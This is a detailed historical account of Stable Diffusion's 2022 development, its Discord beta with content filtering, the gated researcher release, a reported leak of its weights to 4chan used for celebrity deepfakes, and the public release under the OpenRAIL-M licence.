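# Stable Diffusion's August 2022 Discord beta and the release of its weights

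## The model, its makers and the plan to release it, to July 2022

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. Researchers from CompVis, a computer-vision group at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich, and from the video-software company Runway developed it in 2022 on computers that the British start-up Stability AI provided. That August, Stability AI let thousands of invited testers generate images through a bot on the chat platform Discord. Approved researchers could download the model from 10 August, and the public from 22 August. Between those two dates, a copy reportedly leaked to the message board 4chan, where users made sexual images of celebrities.

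The plan was to release a file of the model's weights, the roughly one billion numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a neural network does. Anyone who has the file and the accompanying code can run the model without asking its makers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and the first release of Stable Diffusion had four, v1.1 to v1.4.

### How the model turns words into a picture

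*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the underlying method, latent diffusion, in December 2021. An encoder, trained beforehand, compresses each training picture into a small grid of numbers, its latent representation. The training program adds random noise to that grid, and a second network learns to predict the noise from the noisy grid and the picture's caption. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted and the added noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with a grid of pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times, until the grid is clean. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which guide every step through cross-attention layers in the network that let each part of the grid draw on the relevant words.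 Finally, a decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass.

Earlier diffusion models did all of this on the pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 days on a single data-centre processor, and that generating 50,000 images took about five days. The network runs again at every step, so the amount of computation depends largely on the size of what it processes. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which describes the model's training and limits, the encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds 786,432 numbers. Its latent grid is 64 by 64 with four values per cell, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. Most of what the compression removes is detail that people barely see.

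That saving meant the model could run on a home computer. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of 10 August said it needed under 10 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card and produced 512-by-512 images in a few seconds each. The technology news site The Decoder expected it to need only 5.1 GB, and reported in *Open-source rival for OpenAI's DALL-E runs on your graphics card* (2022) that it also ran on Apple laptops, though in minutes instead of seconds.

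### Hosted services and released weights

The obvious comparison in mid-2022 was OpenAI's DALL·E 2. Users sent in prompts and got pictures back, but the model ran only on OpenAI's computers, so the company could decide who used it and for what.

OpenAI widened access to DALL·E 2 in stages. The research preview began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 18 May OpenAI started to admit up to 1,000 people a week, as Jang announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). On 20 July it began inviting a million more people from its waitlist, who would get free credits each month and could buy more. The content policy banned violent, adult and political images. OpenAI also blocked users from uploading lifelike faces or generating pictures of well-known people such as film stars and leading politicians,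 according to its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). In May it had asked users not to share any photorealistic faces, a restriction it later lifted for faces of people who do not exist, as The Decoder reported.

To enforce this OpenAI used text filters, automated detection and human reviewers. Jang reported that users had made over 3 million images by mid-May, and that the system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those they downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts. (These are figures for what the system caught. They leave open how much it missed.)

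OpenAI also filtered the training data. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company trained classifiers to find sexual and violent images and removed those images before training began. It set the filters to remove too much rather than too little, and lost roughly 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. The filtering made captions with "woman" 14% rarer but those with "man" only 6% rarer, so OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. OpenAI said it filtered so aggressively because a model can always learn something new later, but "it's much harder to make the model forget" something it has learned.

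Of all these measures, only the filtering of the training data would still apply after the weights were released. Prompt filters, reviewers and account bans work because each request passes through the operator's machines, which is not the case when someone runs the model at home. The developers can put a filter in the code they publish, but users can remove it, and the developers cannot recall the file. However, released weights are free to use without an invitation, and outsiders can study the model, alter it and train it further on their own pictures. Emad Mostaque, the founder and chief executive of Stability AI, emphasized these advantages. The Decoder reported in August that he called distrust of the public "paternalistic" and argued that open availability would let a large community develop countermeasures to misuse. The same article noted that Stable Diffusion already produced images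 of prominent people, which DALL·E 2 would not.

### Who did what

Much of what outsiders know about the collaboration comes from the photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court judge, Smith, traced the model to the independent academic work of Robin Rombach, Björn Ommer and others at CompVis, a group formerly at Heidelberg University. (The copyright dispute went on to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.) On 21 December 2021, the day after the latent diffusion paper first appeared, CompVis published the code and weights for its own model on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it added an updated version in April 2022. Both sides in court agreed that Stability AI was not responsible for that earlier model.

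Stability AI contributed computing power. Mostaque, a former hedge-fund analyst, agreed with Rombach to give him and another CompVis researcher access to a cluster of processors that Amazon Web Services supplied to the company. CompVis later thanked Stability AI for "a generous compute donation". Getty argued that the company was unlikely to have paid unless the work was for its own benefit. Stability AI replied that the investment was speculative and had brought it only goodwill. However, Rombach joined the company that autumn. Smith found that Stability AI had been involved in the development, but that the documents did not show to what extent.

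In its announcement, Stability AI named Rombach and Patrick Esser of Runway, a co-author of the latent diffusion paper, as the project's leads. LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, supplied the training data. Stability AI credited EleutherAI, a research collective known for open language models, with support but did not specify what the collective did. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models for download, was to hold the weights. Katherine Crowson, Stability AI's lead generative-AI developer, contributed ideas on conditioning diffusion models.

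Stability AI announced that it had spent the previous month training the model on Ezra-1, a cluster of 4,000 A100s (Nvidia data-centre processors). Press reports repeated the 4,000, but that was the size of the whole cluster. CompVis listed the hardware for the training run as 32 machines with eight A100s each, or 256 in total, and the time as 150,000 hours. These must be processor-hours, since 150,000 hours by the clock would be 17 years. Spread over 256 processors, they come to about 24 days, which fits the announced month well, whereas all 4,000 processors would have needed only a day and a half.

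### The training data

LAION-5B, LAION's collection, is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with its accompanying text from the web page. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) started with some 50 billion such pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They discarded about 90% of them using CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how well a text fits an image. Another classifier detected sexual content in 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million. The team tagged these images but kept them in the dataset so that users could decide what to do with them, and recommended LAION-5B for academic research only. Other researchers later found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, so that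 count does not directly apply to its training data.

The developers first trained the model for 237,000 steps on the English-language subset at 256 by 256 pixels, then for 194,000 steps on 170 million large images at 512 by 512. This produced v1.1. For v1.2 and v1.3, they kept only images that were large enough, probably free of watermarks and estimated by software to be attractive. They made v1.4 by going back to v1.2 and training it for 225,000 steps on a newer selection of attractive images.

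The model card lists no filter for sexual content at any of these stages. It warns that LAION-5B "contains adult material" and that the model is unfit for products without additional safety mechanisms. Smith contrasted this with version 2.0, released that November, whose card does report such a filter. The first version therefore lacked the only one of OpenAI's safeguards that would have remained in effect after the weights were released.

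The estimate of attractiveness came partly from the model's early users. Stability AI credited "ratings from the alpha testers of Stable Diffusion", very probably those in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset that John David Pressman, then a researcher at the company, gathered in AI-art communities on Discord. His bot, which predated the one used in the August test, let volunteers generate images and score them from 1 to 10. The volunteers agreed to put their prompts, pictures and ratings in the public domain, according to Biderman in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*. LAION's founder then used the scores to train a small program that predicts how much people will like a picture. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a first version trained on 5,000 ratings and a second trained on 176,000, plus rated logos and about 250,000 photographs from an online photo competition. The second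 version gave 600 million of LAION's images with English captions a score of 5 or more, and those images went to Rombach and Esser for v1.4.

The testers' taste was only one influence on the model. Taylor and colleagues counted 294 raters, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. But the testers' pictures made up only about a third of those in the second version's training data, and the competition photographs about 60%, so amateur photographers of the 2000s had more influence. Schuhmann also chose between candidate versions by looking at the results and picking what looked best to him. In an audit of the finished predictor, pictures whose captions mention women passed a cut-off of 6.5 more often than chance would suggest, and pictures whose captions mention men less often. Stable Diffusion's cut-off was 5, which lets in nearly a thousand times as many images, so the skew in its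 own training data may well have been milder.

### The plan in June and July

The planning messages are public because Getty submitted them to the court. It chose them to show that Stability AI controlled the release. Mostaque wrote most of them, several to people he wanted money from. They are good evidence of what he intended, but weaker evidence of what the researchers in Munich had agreed to.

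By June Mostaque was regularly discussing training with Rombach, Esser and the CompVis team. On 21 June he wrote to an investment firm, Chaotic Capital, seeking support for "our cutting edge open image model". A week later he wrote to Amazon about preparing for the launch and linked to code on Esser's GitHub page for "the Stable Diffusion Imagen variant we are training". Imagen was Google's unreleased image model, and the name probably refers to the developers' adoption of its idea of using a ready-made text encoder that training leaves unchanged. In a second email that day he described the CompVis team as "part of team stability now". Rombach was not yet an employee, and Smith read the phrase as a friendly description of a collaboration. On 19 July Mostaque wrote in another request for funds that the first version was nearing release.

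Mostaque gave the most detailed plan in a group chat with Stability AI staff and others on 26 July. He said that the announcement would come on Friday 5 August and that the model would go up on the GitHub pages of both CompVis and Stability AI "then". He did not mention a stage for researchers only. He added that Esser and Rombach "would like to release as Apache". The Apache licence, a standard open-source software licence, permits almost any use, including commercial use, and lacks the list of forbidden purposes found in CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence they eventually chose.

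Schuhmann, who was in the chat, asked why they should not release a version called "v1++512" at once, since more models were already due to follow it. Mostaque answered that he did not trust "model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch" and that after the launch it would be "all good". He may have feared that copies would leak, or only that several versions in circulation would confuse people and spoil the announcement. The exchange, as the court quoted it, does not show which. None of the June and July messages that Getty relied on mentions misuse, but Getty was looking for proof of control and had little reason to pick out any that did.

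Stability AI made its announcement on 10 August, five days later than planned. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and the Stability AI GitHub page that Mostaque had promised was still not in place.

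## The Discord beta: how the bot worked, what it blocked and what testers made

Stability AI said that by the time of that announcement, more than 10,000 beta testers were using the model on Discord and making 1.7 million images a day. They did not need the weights, because a bot ran the model for them. Testers typed a request into a chat channel, and the bot posted the pictures there, where other testers could see them. The beta was therefore a hosted service like DALL·E 2, and Stability AI could apply filters and bans in the same way.

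### Getting in, and the dates of the test

People signed up online and Stability AI admitted them in waves, The Decoder reported on 14 August. Chaudhry, in *Stable Diffusion Ultimate Beginner's Guide*, told invited users to expect to wait a day or two after joining the Discord server before they could type in the "Dream" channels, where the bot took requests. Access was free, according to the music-technology site CDM.

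The opening date is uncertain. The best evidence is DiffusionDB, a dataset that researchers at Georgia Tech later copied from the bot's channels. *DIFFUSIONDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) dates all the dataset's messages to August 2022. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) narrows this to two weeks in August, but one of its tables gives the period as 6–20 October. The month must be a mistake, because the bot had closed long before then. If the days are right, the bot was running by 6 August, the day after Mostaque had originally planned to announce the model. It may have served a smaller group earlier. This timing fits a message of 8 August in a group chat that Smith quotes, in which Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, wrote that the name Stable Diffusion was already "getting traction as a service".

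On 23 August, the day after the public release, CDM wrote that "the Discord bot is dead". The bot may have stopped slightly before the release, because the last images in the dataset apparently come from 20 August and Stability AI's website, DreamStudio, was open by the 21st. Either way, it ran at scale for only about two weeks.

### One request, step by step

Chaudhry's guide opens with a set of pictures that he made with another tester. Their request began with !dream, the command that called the bot, followed by the prompt in quotation marks. They asked for an "epic scene" and concept art by seven named artists, and ended the prompt with phrases such as "highly detailed" and "trending on artstation". (ArtStation is a website where illustrators and game artists show their work.) Three settings followed the prompt: -n 6 for six pictures, -g to put them together in one grid, and -s 75 for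 75 steps.

By default, the bot made one picture in 50 steps, each a round of noise removal. The maximum was nine pictures per request and 150 steps. Chaudhry found that ten steps were enough to show the composition and that the picture was nearly finished by 20. Beyond that, he often struggled to see a difference.

The two testers left the guidance scale at its default of 7. This setting controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (c) and once without it (u), and the program uses

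u + s × (c − u),

where s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 this is simply the prediction with the prompt. At s = 7 the program multiplies the difference that the prompt makes by seven. Chaudhry advised staying between 7 and 10, since higher values oversaturated the colours and left discoloured patches. A negative value pushes the picture away from the prompt: Wang and colleagues found a tester who had asked for Superman with the scale at −1 and received a bowl of soup.

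The bot returned the pictures with their seeds, the numbers from which the program produces its starting noise. The seed in Chaudhry's example was 1667540758, and anyone who repeated the request with that seed and the same settings would get the same result. Changing only a detail in the prompt, such as a person's hair colour, would leave the composition much the same. Chaudhry therefore suggested making many quick drafts at 10 or 20 steps, choosing one, and running its seed again at 50 or more.

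Testers could also change the size of the picture, up to about a million pixels. However, the developers had used 512-by-512-pixel pictures in the last stage of training, and larger portraits of one person often had two faces or bodies. The model also had a limit on prompt length. It read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ignored everything after the 75th. In DiffusionDB, an unusually large number of prompts hit that limit.

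### Scale and terms of use

Stability AI's announcement did not mention Discord, but the AI news site ActuIA reported that the 10,000 testers had used the model there. The company's figures work out to about 170 images a day per tester, or 20 a second across the server. At that rate, the testers took less than two days to match the 3 million images that DALL·E 2's users had made by mid-May.

The dataset roughly confirms the number of testers. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, counted 10,380 users and 2.2 million requests in it. That is about six images per request, so 170 images a day would take fewer than 30 requests. But few testers were average. Half of them made 62 requests or fewer in the entire period, while the mean was 213. The most active user had 19,556, or nearly one a minute, day and night, for two weeks. (That entry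 may combine several accounts. McCormack and colleagues left out prompts without a validated user and found a maximum of 5,630, though in a smaller version of the dataset.)

The rate of 1.7 million a day is harder to confirm. Fifteen days at that rate would have produced about 25 million images, but DiffusionDB has 14 million. Stability AI may have announced a peak, or the researchers may have missed some channels. Deleted messages would also lower the count, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 11 million.

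By using the bot, testers agreed to "forfeit all intellectual property rights claims" to what they typed and the images they received, according to the terms that a user called skybrian quoted in the forum thread *Stable Diffusion public release*. The terms placed both in the public domain under CC0, a standard Creative Commons waiver. Anyone, including the testers, could use the images for any purpose, even commercially, and testers had no right to stop others from doing so. This suited Stability AI's plan to publish datasets made from the testers' output.

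The quoted terms applied the waiver only to the Discord beta and DreamStudio, although Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described CC0 as covering everything the model generates. The waiver also affected only the testers' own rights, so a tester who made a picture of an actor could not waive any rights the actor had over the use of their face.

### Rules, blur filter and moderators

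The server's rules banned images that were illegal, hateful or NSFW ("not safe for work"), a label that here covered violent as well as sexual content. The rules also banned personal information in prompts. Stability AI enforced them with an automatic filter, which blurred images it flagged as NSFW, and with human moderators, who deleted messages.

The filter blurred pictures after they were generated. Wang and colleagues describe no automatic check on prompts, whereas DreamStudio restricted requests for sexual or violent images when it opened, according to The Decoder. The blur was strong enough that Wang and colleagues could detect it with a simple test for sharp edges, which made no mistakes on a random sample of 50,000 images. They gave every blurred picture a special score so that other researchers can look up what the filter caught. They do not explain how the filter selected pictures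 to blur.

When the researchers copied the channels in October, two months after the test, they found NSFW pictures that the filter had not blurred and the moderators had not deleted. Volume must have been part of the problem, because moderators can hardly have looked at most of the 20 new images posted every second.

The rules, unlike OpenAI's, apparently allowed pictures of celebrities. Wang and colleagues mention no ban on them in describing the rules, and tens of thousands of pictures of politicians were still in the channels that October. The ban on sexual content covered nudity, at least in principle, but it is unclear how moderators treated, say, a nude in the style of an old master.

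It is also hard to tell what testers thought of the restrictions. Chaudhry went through a dozen of the bot's settings without mentioning the content rules or the filter. He may have left them out because he was writing about technique, or because they rarely got in his way.

Some of the people preparing the release already worried about what would happen without these controls. In the 8 August chat, Passos imagined someone using the open model "without safety safeguards" to make "horrible things" that a hosted service would have filtered out, then posting them as the work of Stable Diffusion. Passos referred to discussions on a separate "Safety Squad" server and suggested giving the academic model a different name from the service. This would have protected the service's reputation but not stopped anyone from making the images.

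### What testers asked for

Most of what is known about the testers' pictures comes from DiffusionDB, a dataset built by students at Georgia Tech. Between 18 and 24 October 2022, they downloaded the messages from the bot's channels, matched each image with its prompt, settings, seed, time and user, and cut the grids into single pictures. On 25 October the team published 14 million images and 1,819,808 different prompts. It replaced usernames with codes and offered a form for removing images. It did not notify the testers or seek an ethical review, and relied on the terms the testers had accepted.

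Testers typically asked for art. Xie and colleagues found the word "detailed" in 30% of requests, "artstation" in 22%, and "painting" and "portrait" in 19% each. McCormack and colleagues say phrases like "trending on artstation" became popular because early prompt guides recommended them. They add that early versions of the model needed such phrases to produce good pictures.

Many testers also asked for the style of a particular artist. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator, appeared in 9.6% of the prompts that mentioned a name, compared with 1.4% for James Jean and 1.1% for Lois van Baarle. Van Baarle later objected that Stability AI treated visual artists differently from musicians, because it had trained a music generator only on royalty-free music. Neither the content rules nor the blur filter addressed this complaint about training data and the imitation of living artists.

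Politicians were a small part of the total. Wang and colleagues counted over 65,000 images with "Donald Trump" in the prompt (about 0.46% of the dataset) and over 48,000 with "Joe Biden" (about 0.34%). Some prompts were unflattering, such as one for a politician "as Gollum with hair" and another for one "arrested in handcuffs". The first is obviously a caricature, but a realistic image of the second could be mistaken for a news photo.

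The researchers searched for other prompts that could mislead people and found one for "scientists putting microchips into a vaccine" and one for a fictional scene of Russian soldiers in Ukraine. They class these as misinformation, which seems too strong for a prompt alone, because the same picture could illustrate a joke, a novel or a false report. The search shows that the bot accepted such requests, but not how common they were.

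Wang and colleagues used CLIP to convert each prompt into 768 numbers, then mapped the prompts so that similar ones were close together. Requests for art were far from requests for photographs, which split into a cluster of objects and a cluster of celebrities. Female celebrities were among the most frequent names, after artists and influential politicians. Some prompts placed these women in a sexual context that the researchers wrote "could be considered nonconsensual pornography". The researchers do not say how many such prompts there were, or how many of the resulting pictures the filter blurred.

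Xie and colleagues list "Donald" and "Trump" as the most strongly linked pair of words in the dataset, followed by "Emma" and "Watson", then "Joe" and "Biden". Their measure compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. It is high when people seldom use one word without the other, so a rare name can outrank a common one. Emma Watson was clearly a recurring subject, but the list does not show which celebrities people requested most.

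### How much of it was NSFW

DiffusionDB has an NSFW score for every image, but the scores are too unreliable to estimate the share of NSFW pictures by counting the high ones. Wang and colleagues used an existing classifier for sexual images and checked it by labelling 5,000 pictures by hand. Its precision was 0.315, so fewer than a third of the pictures it flagged were NSFW. Its adjusted recall was 0.30, meaning it found only about three in ten of the NSFW pictures in the dataset.

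The classifier flagged few images, so the researchers made flagged images half of their sample. Within that sample, it found 97% of the NSFW images. But unflagged images were far more common in the full dataset, so each NSFW image it missed in the sample represented many more outside it. Correcting for this lowered its recall from 97% to 30%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the dataset was NSFW. If 2,500 of the 5,000 pictures were flagged, about 790 of those were NSFW, and the classifier missed about 23 among the other 2,500. For the correction to reduce recall to 30%, unflagged images must have outnumbered flagged ones by about 80 to 1. About 1.3% of the dataset, or some 180,000 images, would then be NSFW. The true figure could easily be quite different, because the estimate depends heavily on those 23 pictures and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they labelled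 images that the bot had already blurred. The classifier also screened only for sexual content, so violent pictures may be missing from the count.

No classifier could have recovered the messages that moderators deleted before October. These probably included some of the worst images, and without them nobody can tell how often testers broke the rules or what share of violations the moderators caught. The testers were also an unusual group. Wang and colleagues suspect that most were AI-art enthusiasts who had used similar models before, and 98.3% of the unique prompts were in English. Testers who knew that others could see their requests and that moderators could remove them may have behaved better than they would have in private. The sexual images of celebrities that reportedly appeared on 4chan that month came from a leaked copy of the weights, not from the bot.

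## The researcher release of 10 August and the leak to 4chan

During the Discord beta, the weights stayed on the computers that ran Stability AI's bot, but the researcher release put copies on other people's machines. The code and the model card were public by 10 August, but people had to request the weights, and the code was of little use without them.

By 10 August, the instructions on CompVis' GitHub page explained the restriction but still had "TODO" in place of the link to the application form. Just before 5 p.m. that day, Munich time, Rombach (2022) replaced it with the address of a form on Stability AI's website, in a change titled *add link to access request form*.

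### Applying for the weights

CompVis offered the checkpoints only for academic research, "to prevent misuse and harm", according to a preserved copy of its instructions, *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion*. The group called this "an experiment in safe and community-driven publication" and said it was working on a public release under a more permissive licence.

Applicants gave an email address and a reason for wanting the model, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who wrote about the launch in late 2022. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion A Model To Rival DALL E 2 With Fewer Restrictions* explained at the time that this application was separate from the beta sign-up. Successful applicants logged in to Hugging Face and downloaded the files from CompVis' pages there. It is unclear who judged the applications, or by what criteria.

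The number of people approved is also uncertain. ActuIA reported that Stability AI planned to make the model available to about 1,000 researchers, a tenth of the number of beta testers, but Stability AI gave no figure in its announcement.

The licence for this stage was four sentences long. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022), the code change that replaced it with the public licence, preserves the deleted text. The licence reserved all rights to the authors, limited the weights to research and forbade recipients to pass them on "directly or indirectly" without the authors' consent. Recipients also had to agree not to distribute harmful, offensive or dehumanizing content made with the model. The licence did not separately forbid making such content in private, although the limit to research would have ruled out most reasons for doing so.

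CompVis listed three checkpoints: v1.1, v1.2 and v1.3. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion public release* announcement of 22 August mentioned only v1.3 as the model "made available to researchers". It was probably the most useful of the three. The developers left out the captions for 10% of its training examples so that the network also learned to predict noise without a prompt, which the guidance formula requires. CompVis listed no such step for v1.1 or v1.2.

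v1.3 was also very close to the version that the public received. By CompVis' count, the developers trained v1.3 for 195,000 steps beyond v1.2, only 30,000 fewer than v1.4. (Stability AI gave the figures as 440,000 and 470,000. It presumably counted from an earlier point, but the difference is again 30,000.)

The researchers who got these files had no common meeting place. Before the public release, one complained in a Hugging Face discussion, *Discord (or similar) for researchers using stable diffusion?*, that they were trying to talk through seven separate comment sections and the GitHub page. Another thought that few members of the Simulacra bot's Discord server were part of the research release. The researchers ran the model on their own machines, where nobody else could see what they made, whereas beta testers worked in shared, moderated channels.

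### Why the gate could not control copies

Hugging Face could check a person's account only when they requested the file. After that, the file worked for anyone who had it. CompVis' instructions told researchers to link the checkpoint to a folder and run a script, which required the file's location but not the user's identity. The file was also easy to copy, since the main network and the text encoder together have 983 million weights, or about 4 GB at four bytes each.

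The licence was the only remaining control, and someone who found the file on a message board had not agreed to it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on sexual deepfakes, describes usage terms as "effectively unenforceable" once a model's weights are openly available. The ban on sharing would also have been hard to enforce, because researchers apparently all downloaded the same files and a leaked copy would not have shown which researcher it came from.

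The chance of a leak depends heavily on the number of recipients. If 1,000 people had the file and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If each person's chance were one in 200, it would be over 99%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how little even careful vetting does to prevent a leak when so many people have a copy.

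The research-stage instructions for CompVis' script do not mention any filter on its output. Esser's update for the public release added the Safety Classifier, along with an invisible watermark to help viewers recognise machine-made pictures. Anyone who ran a leaked copy with the script before that update apparently got unfiltered images.

### The warning of 8 August

Two days before the announcement, people working on the release discussed how to deal with criticism. In the chat that Smith quotes, Schuhmann proposed a joint video with "a big influencer" to answer controversial questions in advance. Mostaque replied that they did not need an influencer and could give regular updates to their existing community. He also said he "had to shift a bunch of stuff around", which may refer to the missed date of 5 August.

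Passos then warned about "horrible things" being posted under Stable Diffusion's name. To explain why the open model needed a different name from the service, he compared it with CompVis' earlier latent diffusion model, which was purely academic. If people complained about that model's output, its developers could point to the model card, which acknowledged biases and advised against using the model in products.

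That answer would be less convincing for Stable Diffusion, because people already knew Stability AI's service by that name. Passos thought that the service and the open model "may be hard to disentangle" in a backlash, and that separate names would benefit both CompVis and Stability AI.

Smith could not tell how much Passos knew about the release arrangements, though Passos seemed to regard the model as a CompVis product. His proposal came very late, and the partners kept the single name. In Stability AI's announcement two days later, Passos said he was happy to work with both groups on releasing the models "safely and ethically".

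### The evidence for the leak

Passos was worried about what people would do with the model once it was open, but some may have had it before then. According to *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the model reportedly leaked on 4chan, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The entry is dated 17 August 2022, a week after the researcher release and five days before the public one.

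The entry also shows the confusion Passos had predicted. Its title refers to 4chan users abusing "Stable Diffusion", without distinguishing the file from the service. The entry lists Stability AI both as the company that deployed the system and, along with the celebrities, as one of the parties harmed.

The database's editors cite one news report, a TechCrunch article, and do not explain how they chose 17 August. It could be the day the file appeared, the day someone posted pictures made with it, or the day a journalist noticed.

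Two other accounts mention a leak. In its report on the public release, ActuIA wrote that the model had already leaked online and that people, particularly on 4chan, had used it to make nude images of public figures and pornographic scenes. It named no source. Casper and colleagues wrote that the weights leaked online "a few days" before 22 August, which fits the database's date. However, they also wrote that the plan was to give approved applicants the model on 22 August, when such applicants could download it from 10 August. They seem to have confused the researcher release with the public one, so their account is not reliable on details of timing.

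The three accounts of the leak may not be independent, in which case together they are no better than one. ActuIA and the MIT researchers both wrote after the public release and could have taken the story from the same news coverage. The database places the leak on 4chan, while ActuIA and the MIT researchers say only that it was online. 4chan users may have posted the file first or picked it up from somewhere else.

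Other coverage from the period does not mention a leak. On 21 August The Decoder wrote that it expected the model on GitHub "in the next few days". Know Your Meme's *Stable Diffusion*, a history of the model's use in internet memes, dates the surge of interest on 4chan's technology board to late August, after the public release. These omissions are weak evidence against a leak, since The Decoder's update was a few sentences long and a meme encyclopedia has little reason to report one. However, 4chan users could download the weights legitimately from 22 August, so a celebrity picture from the end of the month need not have come from a leaked copy.

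None of the three accounts identifies the leaked checkpoint or explains how the file got out. If an approved researcher passed it on, it was v1.1, v1.2 or v1.3, most likely v1.3. The developers and whoever ran the bot and DreamStudio also had the weights, and someone among them could have had v1.4 before its release. The leak came a week after the first outside downloads, which makes a researcher the obvious suspect, but someone could also have copied the file from a researcher's computer without permission.

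The database entry and ActuIA agree that the pictures were sexual and showed famous people, but neither names a victim or estimates how many pictures there were. It is therefore unclear whether a few users were experimenting or many were making such images regularly.

The events these accounts describe were certainly possible. The developers had not filtered sexual images out of the training data, the model could draw recognisable celebrities, and some Discord testers had already tried prompts that placed famous women in sexual contexts. It also makes sense that the reported victims were famous, because in August the model could draw a person from a name alone only if it had learned their face from the training data. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes how DreamBooth changed this in September. DreamBooth could teach a model a new face from three to five pictures, which extended the risk from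 public figures to anyone with a few photos online.

Some kind of leak probably happened, since many people had the file, passing it on was easy, and no source disputes the story. 4chan users also likely made sexual images of celebrities in August, given what the model could do. But the evidence does not establish how many they made, or whether they made them before 22 August.

### Stability AI's response and the release date

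Stability AI does not appear to have explained publicly how the file leaked, or whether it tried to find the leaker. Mostaque's comments from around the release are about misuse in general. In an interview with the columnist Parmy Olson, whose article ran in the Taipei Times (2022), he predicted that 99% of users would have good intentions. When Olson suggested that the model would cause disruption, he answered that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway".

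He also told Olson that developers in Russia had already replicated the model. He may have meant a leaked copy, but he could equally have meant an authorised download or a model they had trained themselves. Olson does not mention a leak.

There is no direct evidence that the leak changed the launch date. On 10 August Stability AI had promised a public release "soon", and the next day Esser wrote on Twitter that he was working on a more permissive release. ActuIA reported that Hugging Face's legal, ethics and technology teams had worked with Stability AI on the 22 August release, which included a long new licence, a further checkpoint and the Safety Classifier. They are unlikely to have done all of this in the five days after 17 August.

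According to Olson, Mostaque said he had relied on several thousand developers and supporters, who discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model. A release within two weeks of the announcement was consistent with what Stability AI had said before the leak. Mostaque may still have brought the date forward by a few days, because holding back the official file would have achieved less once a copy was circulating, but he did not give Olson that explanation.

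The approval process ended on 22 August. Hugging Face's download page described the model as "available to all", and users only had to tick a box to accept the new licence. If the leak did happen on 17 August, it gave people without approval access five days early.

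## The public release of 22 August: safeguards, objections and responsibility

On Monday 22 August 2022, CompVis opened its download pages to everyone. The code was on GitHub, and the weights for all four checkpoints, v1.1 to v1.4, were on Hugging Face. Stability AI recommended v1.4, which had only slightly more training than the v1.3 that researchers had received. Its *Stable Diffusion public release* announcement linked to these pages, the model card, a public demonstration, a code notebook for running the model, and DreamStudio. The model now needed 6.9 GB of graphics card memory. Stability AI recommended Nvidia cards for now and promised versions for AMD and Apple hardware.

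DreamStudio ran v1.4 on Stability AI's computers, so its users did not need the file or a powerful graphics card. It was free at first, according to *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022). Olson wrote in the Taipei Times that Mostaque told her the company would make money by charging for special access and selling licences to generate famous characters.

People who downloaded the model could already do things that DreamStudio did not offer. Willison described what they had built within a week. One Reddit user made a crude drawing of a desert with a few grey buildings under a dome, and the model turned it into a detailed futuristic city with the same composition. Another ran a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the model frame by frame to make it look like 3D animation. Others published a graphical interface, demonstrated a Photoshop plug-in and wrote instructions for running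 the model on Apple computers.

### The licence

The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence let anyone use the weights, commercially or not, and redistribute them, provided they accepted a list of prohibited uses. The prohibited uses Willison mentions include breaking the law, generating false information, discriminating against people and giving medical advice. Anyone who redistributed the model had to include the licence, and anyone who built a service on it had to make the terms available to users.

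Smith quotes the copyright notice, which names "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", so they were the obvious people to enforce the terms. The licence also counted anyone the owners authorised to grant it as a licensor, but unlike the November licence for version 2.0, it did not name Stability AI. Stability AI told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility".

The licence would have been hard to enforce. The owners would have had to identify who had made a picture on a private computer, then sue them. Someone depicted in a picture was not a party to the licence and would probably have had to rely on other law, such as privacy or defamation. The terms probably mattered most to companies, which operate in public and have lawyers to review licences.

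CompVis permitted commercial services but called the weights "research artifacts" and repeated the model card's warning about using them in products. Stability AI was already offering a commercial service through DreamStudio, though it restricted some prompts.

### How the Safety Classifier judged a picture

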